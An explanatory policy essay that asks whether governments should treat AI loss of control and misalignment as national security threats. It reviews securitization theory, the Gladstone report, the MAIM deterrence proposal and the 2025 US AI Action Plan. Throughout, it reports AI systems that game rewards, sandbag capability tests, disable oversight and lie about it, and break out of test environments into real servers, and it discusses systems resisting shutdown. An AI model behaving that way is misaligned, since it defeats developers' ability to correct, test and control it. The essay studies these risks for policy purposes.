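# Loss of control and misalignment presented as national security threats

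## What loss of control means and what a security frame does

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that experts wrote for governments, traces the worry back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Governments took it up much later. In 2023 the British government listed loss of control separately from misuse on the agenda of its AI Safety Summit, as Hadshar noted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023).

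Some researchers, officials and lawmakers now argue that an AI system acting against its makers' intentions threatens national security, and that governments should treat it accordingly. Treating a problem as a national security matter brings money, secrecy and legal powers. It also encourages people to look for an enemy, which could lead them to neglect loss of control, since it can happen without one.

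### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is when a person or a state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or to attack a power grid's computers. The system does what its user asks.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that it can arise in training "without any adversary involved". This is because engineers train a neural network on data and rewards, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line as they would with ordinary software. The network's behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of numerical settings that nobody can simply read.

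Training can go wrong because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. In one experiment that CNAS describes, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping objects. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. Chatbots have a similar fault. In another experiment, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, but did not improve the answers.

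An AI system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. Researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training was impossible to distinguish from getting the coin. This is called goal misgeneralization.

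These are toy cases, but the fault has done harm outside the laboratory. Hadshar cites a health care screening system, in use in 2019, that no hostile actor had tampered with. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. American hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illness.

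Loss of control, in the strict sense of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires a good deal more than misalignment. One or more AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him was misaligned, since no one intended such output, but its makers could still change it or switch it off. For the severe case, three conditions have to hold together:

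- The system has the capabilities to undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers.
- It has a propensity to use them that way, whether through misalignment or because someone instructed it to.
- People have deployed it where it can do damage. A system with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer service chatbot lacks.

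Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them first. In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, sparse evidence of goal misgeneralization, and no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported early signs of the relevant capabilities in laboratory tests, though not at levels that would allow loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

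The terms overlap. A malicious user could set an AI system loose on purpose, in which case misuse causes the loss of control. A saboteur could tamper with a model so that it behaves much as a misaligned one would, and CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect both. The distinction still matters because the right response depends on the cause. A government can arrest or deter a hostile user, but neither works on an AI agent that has learned the wrong goals.

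### Safety and security

In English, safety means protection from unintended harm, such as accidents and faults, and security means protection from harm that someone intends. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) takes this distinction from engineering and applies it to AI. At an airport, the mechanic who inspects the engine works on safety, and the guard who scans the luggage works on security. Chinese uses a single word, *ānquán*, for both, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out.

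Safety engineers measure how often a part fails, add a backup and test again, and they can assume that the part is not trying to pass the test. Security officers assume an opponent who studies their defences and adapts, so they rely on secrecy, surveillance, deterrence and arrest. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy feared that the security approach would crowd out the safety approach. It compared worrying only about misuse to asking who is flying an aeroplane without checking the aeroplane's condition.

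Misalignment is a safety problem in its cause, since there is no attacker, but its symptoms can look a lot like an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Safety engineers usually assume that a faulty part won't deceive the people testing it. That assumption may not hold for these models, so there is a fair case for borrowing methods from people who are used to deception, though it is harder to say how much of their method carries over.

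### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, the theory of securitization describes what happens when someone calls a problem a matter of security. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, developed it from the late 1980s. It starts from the idea that "security" is a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise or a bet does. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that when a representative of the state utters the word, he or she claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block the danger.

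A securitizing actor first declares that something poses an existential threat to a referent object, the theory's term for whatever is supposedly in danger, such as a nation, an economy or humanity. This declaration is only a move, which an audience then accepts or rejects. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, quotes Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde as writing that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it". If the audience does accept it, exceptional measures follow that ordinary politics would not have allowed.

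Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows why the audience can be difficult to identify. Prime Minister Tony Blair was the actor, and he presented Iraq as the threat. The public did not support him morally, but Parliament's formal agreement was enough for war. The audience that counts therefore depends on who can authorize the measure. Scholars also complain that the theory's founders never said clearly how to recognize acceptance. One proposal is to look for a change in policy. This test is rough, since policies can change a little or a lot, but it is better than counting speeches.

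The theory does not establish whether the danger is real. An official can securitize a trivial problem or fail to securitize a grave one, and Wæver warned that those in power can easily use securitization for their own ends. He also doubted that it suits every kind of problem. He described security as a contest of wills in which one side tries to override the sovereignty of another. Environmental damage is generally unintentional. This doesn't make it less serious, but it does take it "out of the realm of will", so thinking in terms of threat and defence suits it poorly.

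Misalignment raises the same difficulty because, like river pollution, it does not originate in hostile intent. Unlike a polluted river, however, a sufficiently capable misaligned system might hide the problem from inspectors.

People can call AI a security issue without calling for emergency powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, distinguishes threat language from risk language. Threat language names an adversary and justifies exceptional steps such as secrecy. Risk language describes diffuse future harms and leads to precautions, monitoring and safety margins within ordinary regulation. The study found mostly risk language in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, although the order named national security among the things at stake. Technical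 organisations more often named humanity as the thing to be protected (the "referent object"), which scholars call macrosecuritization. Critics have objected to securitizing AI at both the national level and the level of humanity. Misalignment seems to fit risk language better, because risk language does not require an adversary.

### One break-in, read four ways

*Securitisation Theory*, an introductory text from E-International Relations, reduces the analysis to three questions: security for whom, from what and by whom. An invented case shows how much the answers can differ.

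Suppose an American AI developer in 2025 is testing how well an agent finds flaws in software. The engineers give it a copy of a logistics firm's system on a network meant to be sealed, and reward it for every customer record it recovers. The agent finds a faulty link to the internet, locates the real firm, enters its servers with a password that an employee had reused, and copies the real records. No one told it to leave the test. An engineer notices after forty minutes and shuts it down.

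| Reading | Who or what is the threat | What needs protection | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | A person at the developer who meant it to happen | The firm's computers and records | The FBI and federal prosecutors | Seize logs, question staff, bring charges |
| Product defect | A faulty agent and careless testing | Customers and bystanders | Civil courts, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission | Award damages, order better testing |
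| Foreign exploitation | A hostile state that steals the agent or copies its method | The country's networks and its lead in AI | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency | Warn other firms, close the flaw, guard the model against theft |
| Loss of control | The agent's own learned aims | People's ability to direct and stop AI systems | No agency with a clear duty; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes nearest | Reproduce the behaviour, trace its cause in training, advise against release |

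Treating the incident as a crime probably fails first. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, but the engineers intended a sealed test, and software cannot stand trial. Investigators who find no guilty person close the case even though the agent is still there.

A civil court can do more, because someone left a link open and the firm lost data as a result. A judge can put a price on the damage, and the developer will seal its network properly next time. The court is less likely to address what the agent learned in training, which is that any route to the records counts as success. A stronger successor trained the same way may find a route that no one thought to seal.

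Security officials would quickly know how to respond to the foreign exploitation reading. The reading is sensible, because if the agent can get into the firm's servers, so can a spy who steals the agent. But it shifts the concern from a system that acted against its makers' wishes to misuse, where somebody else might steal and use the system as a weapon. Protecting the agent from theft does not change how it behaves in its owner's hands.

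The agent's conduct was not strictly a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because the engineer regained control easily and within the hour. It was misaligned behaviour that met all three conditions on a small scale, since the agent had the skill to get out, a disposition to use it, and an opportunity. The response to such behaviour is mostly research. In 2025 the body best placed to do that research was CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, known until that year as the US AI Safety Institute. It could test models and give advice, but it had no power to forbid a release.

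All four readings can be true of the same forty minutes. The last two both treat the break-in as a national security matter, but it is easier to win support for the foreign exploitation reading because it involves a foreign enemy. An official could declare AI a threat to the nation, persuade Congress, win a large budget and spend all of it on keeping out foreign spies. By the theory's standard, that would be a successful securitization, even though it did nothing about misalignment.

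### Four questions for the evidence

1. Do officials still name misalignment as distinct from misuse? A law or strategy that speaks only of "malicious actors" has lost the concern, however grave its tone.
2. Does misalignment receive money or authority? Holding a hearing commits nobody to anything. A budget line, a staff, or a power to demand information or stop a release suggests that an audience with something to give has accepted the claim.
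3. Would the measures work when there is no adversary? One way to check is to imagine that every spy, thief and terrorist has gone, and to ask what the measure would still do. Vetting employees would do very little. Testing whether a model behaves differently when it is under observation would be as useful as before.
4. Do the measures outlast the government that adopted them? A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in a day, whereas undoing a statute takes Congress. An office can also keep its staff and budget through a change of government and lose its original purpose, so the first question has to be put again after each election.

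## The position that loss of control is itself a national security threat

People who take this position consider an uncontrolled AI system a national security threat in its own right, alongside hostile states and terrorists. They judge a threat by the harm it could do and by who would have to deal with it. Neither depends on anyone's intentions, so they see no reason for national security institutions to wait until a hostile actor is involved.

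### A threat without an enemy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It compares an escaped AI agent to a rogue state such as North Korea, which has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. An escaped agent could steal in the same way, keep copies of itself in scattered data centres, and break into cameras and private messages to find material for blackmail. Governments already treat these acts as attacks when a foreign state commits them. Losing a city's water supply would harm its residents just as much if nobody had intended it.

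Nobody knows when a system might be able to do this. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that AI will probably match human ability across a broad range of tasks if present trends continue.

A company can shut down its own servers, but it has no authority over a copy of its model running on somebody else's machines in another country. Nor can the company restore a power grid or assure a nuclear-armed government that an attack on its networks did not come from Washington, whereas a state can at least attempt these things.

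Researchers at RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military, ran an exercise in which participants responded to such a crisis as the president's most senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had struck and nobody knew who was behind it. About a week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through the world's networks, with no known motive. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses they favoured against China were incompatible with those they favoured against terrorists or a rogue AI. A wrong guess in the first week could therefore have meant retaliating against a country that had done nothing.

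The players' comments support the claim that a state would have to respond, but they also support the view that it could do little alone. Many said that AI talent is in private companies and that the government might need the laboratories' help. Some doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread so far. The exercise provides no evidence of how likely such an attack is, because the researchers wrote the rogue agents into the script.

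This position does not depend heavily on loss of control being likely, because defence institutions routinely plan for disasters they think unlikely. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND take the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, they accept that its timing and form are uncertain but plan for it anyway, because a government that dismissed the possibility would have no ideas ready if AGI arrived. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the same advice to governments in general.

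This reasoning works even if the danger is remote, but some people use it to support more than it can. A small chance of disaster easily justifies a contingency plan, which takes some staff time. Forbidding companies to build something needs a much stronger justification, because a ban burdens everyone even if the danger never comes. The Gladstone report of 2024 proposed both contingency planning and prohibitions.

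### What the Gladstone report argued

In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a four-person company, to study the dangers of advanced AI. Gladstone's account, reproduced in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, dates the commission to October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, while GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates it to November. Gladstone says the subject was "weaponized and misaligned AI", so misalignment was a concern from the start.

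*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian government officials, people at cloud companies and AI safety organizations, security experts, and contacts inside the leading AI laboratories. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who founded the company, wrote it with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who later testified to Congress.

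They sorted catastrophic risks into two categories, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization covers using AI as a weapon or to make one, for example in cyberattacks or in designing a pathogen. This includes a foreign power stealing a model from an American developer and using it against the United States. They defined loss of control as the result of a failure to align AGI, after which a system might become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

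The argument for the second danger is familiar in AI safety. A system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable system with slightly wrong aims therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if no one gave it a hostile purpose. The authors conceded that the degree of risk was uncertain and that, without direct evidence either way, they had to rely on theory.

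In their account competition makes both dangers worse. Laboratories that race each other have a reason to spend on new capabilities rather than on safety, and as the technology spreads, more people are in a position to misuse it or lose control of it. The authors concluded that the government had to intervene, and they set out five lines of effort:

1. **Interim safeguards, within one to three years.** The president would set up an AI Observatory to follow the technology, impose temporary safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and control the supply of advanced chips.
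2. **Preparedness.** Agencies would train staff, agree on the warning signs of an AI emergency, and write contingency plans for particular scenarios.
3. **Research and standards.** The government would pay for safety research, including work on alignment methods that would still hold for AGI.
4. **Law, from about the fourth year.** Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to license AI development, and would make developers liable for harm under civil and criminal law.
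5. **International rules.** A treaty would carry the safeguards abroad, an International AI Agency would verify that countries kept to them, and allies would jointly control the chip supply.

The fourth line included emergency powers. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who went through all 284 pages of the report, describes a power to suspend licences and order precautions, up to a general halt to AI development. A company could sue for its losses if the order later proved unjustified. He also describes a proposed duty of care for developers that included preventing the infiltration of other people's systems, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

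Much of this would be useful even if there were no spies or terrorists, including alignment research and a regulator who could stop a dangerous training run. The authors did not treat misalignment as a problem of preventing theft. By Mowshowitz's account, they also warned that tests could fail on very capable systems, which might recognize a test and manipulate it.

### The computing thresholds

Harris and his colleagues proposed deciding which systems need a licence by the amount of computing used to train them, counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. They based this on the "AI breakout timeline", the time that someone starting from scratch would need to train a system equal to the best in existence. The term echoes nuclear policy, where breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. In their worked example, they aimed for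 a breakout timeline of 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, under worst-case assumptions.

A simplified calculation converts a target in months into a limit on computing power. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, by an estimate that Mowshowitz cites. Doing that in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, requires about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is roughly what 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A regulator who wants 18 months' warning therefore has to keep unlicensed developers below that level. The limit is lower under worst-case assumptions. If better algorithms could match GPT-4 with a tenth of the computing, the same warning time would allow only about 110 chips.

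The example regime had tiers, and the higher a model's tier, the stricter the rules. Mowshowitz accepted the structure but proposed much higher numbers.

| Tier | Gladstone's example starts at | Mowshowitz would start at | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ | The developer tests the model; a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, moves it to Tier 3 |
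| 3 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁶ | The developer needs approval and must guard the model's weights, its learned numerical settings |
| 4 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest, more likely 10²⁸ | Nobody may train the model |

The top two tiers correspond fairly closely to the report's two dangers. Tier 3 guards against a leak, which the authors called irreversible because nobody can recall a model once copies are circulating. Tier 4 bans models they thought too likely to escape control.

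GPT-4 itself belonged in Tier 4, as did Google's Gemini Ultra, so the example would have outlawed a kind of model that people were already using at work. Mowshowitz pointed out that regulators would then have to withdraw the existing models or give their makers a permanent monopoly, and he found neither option reasonable. He thought such a ban was at least arguable for the generation after GPT-4.

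A co-author of the report replied that the numbers were all examples, not recommendations, that showed how a regulator could derive consistent thresholds. The co-author added that the report included several disclaimers to that effect and that the field moved too fast for any fixed number to stay current. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat the figures as a proposal anyway, and that an example should be a number its author would choose.

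He was right that a worked example in a plan for legislators is a suggestion, even with a disclaimer. The reply does successfully defend the method, though, and a commenter on Mowshowitz's essay gave a decent reason for starting with a low threshold. Algorithms improve, so a given amount of computing produces a more dangerous model each year, while regulators rarely tighten a threshold once they have set it. Another commenter warned that a legal limit on computing would push researchers to do more with less, which would make computing a worse measure of danger.

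Since the paper proposed a limit at 10²⁵, companies have released models far stronger than GPT-4, and nobody has permanently lost control of one. This is evidence that the proposed limit was too low, but it does not refute the case for some limit.

### The unnamed interviewees

The interviews were the new evidence for readers who did not already accept the theory, but the report did not name the people it quoted. Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the report's picture, thought this part would fail to convince an informed sceptic.

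Mowshowitz objected that the report quoted three of its roughly 200 interviewees to support the claim that the laboratories lacked defences against loss of control. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most worried. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of the interviewees thought their own laboratory was unprepared, but the report did not include that figure.

Gladstone had a legitimate reason to keep its interviewees anonymous, since employees who criticize their laboratory may lose their jobs. But it could have protected them just as well while publishing a table of how many people it asked and how many shared each worry.

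The numbers that did appear were hard to interpret. Gladstone asked people how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with global and irreversible effects during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent. Mowshowitz noted that the wording could include an AI-assisted swing in a presidential election. No event that year clearly qualified, which doesn't refute any of the estimates but counts more against the higher ones.

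One anecdote has held up better. An interviewee described a major laboratory testing newly enhanced agents without monitoring or controls, even though it did not understand their abilities well. Mowshowitz called the practice terrible but thought the actual risk at the time was probably minimal. The anecdote seems more credible after the break-in at Hugging Face, which also happened during a test.

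### What the commission meant

The State Department paid for the report but did not adopt it, and the title page carries a disclaimer that the contents do not reflect the views of the department or the US government. Some coverage blurred this distinction. The news site DailyAI opened its article with "A US government-commissioned report says" and then referred to an "extinction-level threat". The same article put the cost at $250,000, which, if correct, is a small sum for the federal government.

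In securitization theory, the Harrises and Beall made a "securitizing move", and the fact that the government commissioned their report shows that somebody there was willing to hear it. There is a little evidence of a wider audience. When Gladstone AI followed the report with a policy guide for Congress, its press release quoted Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who credited the team with bringing the department's leaders up to speed on advanced AI. Companies choose favorable quotes for their press releases, but Bunnell's statement does suggest that senior officials listened.

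### What became of the recommendations

The steps governments took after February 2024 resemble Gladstone's plan in only a few ways. Governments had other reasons for some of those steps, so a resemblance does not prove that the plan influenced them.

No AI Observatory exists. CAISI does part of the Observatory's intended job by testing models, but it cannot impose the temporary safety rules proposed for adoption within three years. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not impose them either. It applies mainly to the government rather than to private companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

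Chip controls came closest to Gladstone's design in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Framework, which CNAS (2025) describes as an unprecedented set of rules on access to computing around the world. President Trump rescinded it and set out to sell American AI abroad. Part of the idea survived in the Action Plan, which proposes exploring ways to verify where exported chips are. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank that had championed location verification, welcomed the proposal as a way to catch smugglers.

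The government took the opposite position from the Gladstone report on releasing model weights. The report considered a published model impossible to recall and would have barred publication above a threshold. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* recounts that the Action Plan encourages developers to publish because it says America should lead in open models.

Contingency planning should have been the easiest of the Gladstone report's proposals to carry out, since it needs no new law and restricts nobody, but it was still under discussion almost two years later. Players in the RAND exercises, which Smith and colleagues wrote up in October 2025, said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for a plan against rogue agents. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and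 elsewhere to discuss "no-regrets" preparations for misuse and loss of control, meaning steps worth taking whatever happens.

Congress has not created the licensing agency or the liability regime, but two of the more drastic ideas returned as proposals in the summer of 2026. The fellowship announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, also from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, and a call from leading scientists for a new international body.

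Officials stayed more interested in proposals about foreign adversaries, such as tracking smuggled chips, than in proposals about the behaviour of American models. Mowshowitz had offered an explanation in 2024, writing that almost everyone in national security can imagine only concrete scenarios, and many only those with a foreign human enemy. He thought most of the risk lay in the AI systems themselves, but he advised advocates to stress such scenarios because the scenarios were real and enough to justify many of the right measures. The tactic is sensible, but it encourages officials to worry about theft rather than about how the models behave.

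### Loss of control among RAND's five problems

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, makes loss of control part of a wider defence agenda. Before joining RAND he had run the Pentagon's work on the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and in March 2025 he put the list to a Senate subcommittee as a checklist for the next one. He and Predd had published it the month before. The five problems are:

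- **Wonder weapons:** AGI suddenly gives one country a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back.
- **Systemic shifts:** the balance of power moves towards the countries that adopt AGI best, whoever invents it.
- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI coaches people without training through the making of dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities:** AGI acts with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage.
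- **Instability:** the race for AGI leads countries to misjudge one another and start a conflict.

Mitre lists loss of control under artificial entities, and imagines an AGI that escapes its confinement and acts across the internet. It could be misaligned and cause harm that nobody intended, and in the extreme case it would resist being turned off because resisting served its objectives. Misalignment is separate from misuse, which is listed under nonexperts.

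The list includes less about what to do. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre said the government should understand the technology, look for military uses by getting AI into the hands of the people who would operate it, and prepare for contingencies. His first example of a contingency is a loss of control, and another is a Chinese lead. Under this agenda, the government would deal with misalignment mainly by planning for emergencies it might cause. Mitre did not ask for alignment research or for tests before a model's release.

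According to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave that June, he stressed that progress on one problem could make another worse. His second task is an example. If a military rushes AGI into service to stay ahead of China, a misaligned system could reach more networks, and people would have less time to notice its faults. Because the list doesn't rank the five problems, a defence ministry will probably start with the ones it already knows how to work on, which involve rivals and weapons.

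### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a threat on par with rival states and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is the least understood of the three and could permanently undermine national security. They describe several ways control could be lost.

Companies and armed forces could hand more and more decisions to AI systems to keep up with their rivals, until they depended on the systems too much to switch them off. Gladstone's definition doesn't cover this scenario, because it can happen without any system failing or disobeying. Mowshowitz had criticized the report for that gap. Misuse could also lead to loss of control, if a single person released a powerful agent with instructions to survive and spread.

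Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an accident in automated AI research. In their example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies. The copies design a better generation of AI, which designs the next. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They call this process an intelligence recursion. They believe that at full speed, with today's safeguards, it would lead to loss of control by default, and that nobody could safely rehearse the later stages.

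A government might go ahead anyway, accepting a chance of disaster above one in ten, if its officials believed that a rival would otherwise get there first. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back. The paper argues that a rival that builds a superintelligence endangers every country if it loses control of it, and can dominate every other country if it keeps control, so other countries have reason to disable the project before it finishes. They can do so fairly easily, because large data centres are hard to hide and even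 harder to defend. According to the paper, a government that understands this will not start a race for dominance.

The sabotage would escalate from spying to covert tampering with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort to missile strikes. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make these steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It argues that this standoff already exists by default, and that governments need to recognize and maintain it.

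They preferred this to three other strategies. They argued that leaving developers alone would give dangerous systems to anyone who wanted them. They thought a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. A single American project to build superintelligence in the desert, they argued, would be visible from space and would invite attack.

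MAIM addresses one cause of loss of control, the haste that leads governments to accept the risk. It does not change the AI system itself. Without rival states there would be no threat of sabotage, but a careless laboratory could still lose control of its model. Deterrence also requires an identifiable project and a moment to strike. Neither exists when people gradually hand decisions over to machines, and an agent that escapes during a routine test does so before any foreign government can learn of it and respond.

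Covert sabotage could make misalignment harder to identify. The paper suggests corrupting a rival's training data or weights, and notes that training is unpredictable enough to hide this. Engineers who then found their model behaving strangely would not know whether it had learned the wrong aims or been tampered with by a foreign agency. They might spend weeks looking for sabotage when the fault lay in their own reward system, or the reverse. The RAND players also had trouble attributing an attack, but here the deterrent would create the problem.

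The paper proposes measures against misalignment, but only after a note that the main idea is complete and readers could skip to the conclusion. For a single model, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend rewarding good behaviour and penalizing bad. They also recommend altering the model's internal workings directly, since a model that has learned only to behave well may be hiding its aims. They would take its values from the votes of a citizens' assembly. For a population of AI systems doing research, they would also cut the systems off from outside networks and have people and other AI systems monitor them for signs of deception. They consider these methods reasonable for today's individual systems but inadequate for a recursion, which they currently advise against.

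They reject Gladstone's proposal to license developers, because good practice in AI changes every year and, they argue, most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume that developers share responsibility when someone uses their systems to cause grave harm, which would give companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards. They also want mandatory government tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon. Both measures concern malicious users. They propose no comparable duty for loss of control, only a list of methods that a project "could consider implementing", so developers could decide for themselves how closely to examine what their models were trying to do.

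## The position that misalignment is a reliability problem for defence and intelligence

Some people want armed forces to fund alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably act as intended, for the same reason that armed forces pay to test aircraft. Soldiers and intelligence analysts can't safely depend on a system if they can't predict what it will do. The argument doesn't depend on any belief about human extinction, so a general who finds escaped AI far-fetched can still accept it. The White House used this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has based a programme on it.

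### The customer's case

Unreliable software has already led to military deaths. According to CNAS, a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting a Scud at Dhahran in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Decades of testing have made this kind of software reasonably dependable, and engineers can trace its rules, but they cannot trace a neural network's behaviour in the same way.

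American forces are using neural networks widely anyway. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) reported that over 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform within five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. It is also bringing models from several companies onto its most restricted networks. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, points out that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, often produce falsehoods unpredictably, and that a recent Marine Corps field manual warns about trusting them.

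The commercial market may not solve this problem. A company that sells a writing assistant loses little if one answer in a thousand is strange, but that rate is far too high for a system that helps to choose targets. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams that want to join the agency's programme, argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. CNAS and the Gladstone report also blame competition between AI laboratories. If these explanations are right, the government will get too little research on such problems unless it pays for it.

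The argument is also easy for a government to accept because it restricts nobody. Supporters of reliability research only have to persuade officials to buy better equipment, while supporters of licensing have to persuade them to restrict companies.

### What the Action Plan asks for

The relevant item in the Action Plan is headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, to explain and predict its behaviour. AI control usually means measures that keep an AI system safe to use even if its aims are wrong. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack.

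In the text that AGORA reproduces, the White House says that experts know broadly how LLMs work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, which makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. With research breakthroughs, the United States would be "better able to use AI systems to their fullest potential" in national security. The White House describes the harm as difficulty in using unpredictable systems, and does not mention what such a system might do to people outside the mission.

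Three recommended actions follow:

- DARPA should lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research.
- The government should give the same subjects priority in its next national plan for AI research.
- The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and universities should organize a hackathon, in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

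Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treats this call for investment as central to the plan. That overstates its importance, since the item contains three of about a hundred recommendations, and most of the others concern faster adoption, data centres and exports. One of those is that the Defense Department should try to switch permanently to the AI version of a task as quickly as practicable once it has successfully automated it, and the department does not have to wait for the interpretability research first.

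Neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in the plan's recommendations. The White House uses "alignment" of AI models once, when it asks CAISI to check Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's talking points. An official reading the plan would therefore not learn that a model can acquire the wrong goal in training. The research would still help with that problem, because engineers who can explain a model's outputs are better placed to notice a wrong goal.

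The plan treats dangerous capabilities quite differently, in a separate item on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The item covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and new security vulnerabilities. CAISI is to work with developers to test the most capable systems for these risks. The White House explains that the risks in American models probably preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. It also wants CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors (hidden instructions that change a system's behaviour when triggered) and "other malicious behavior".

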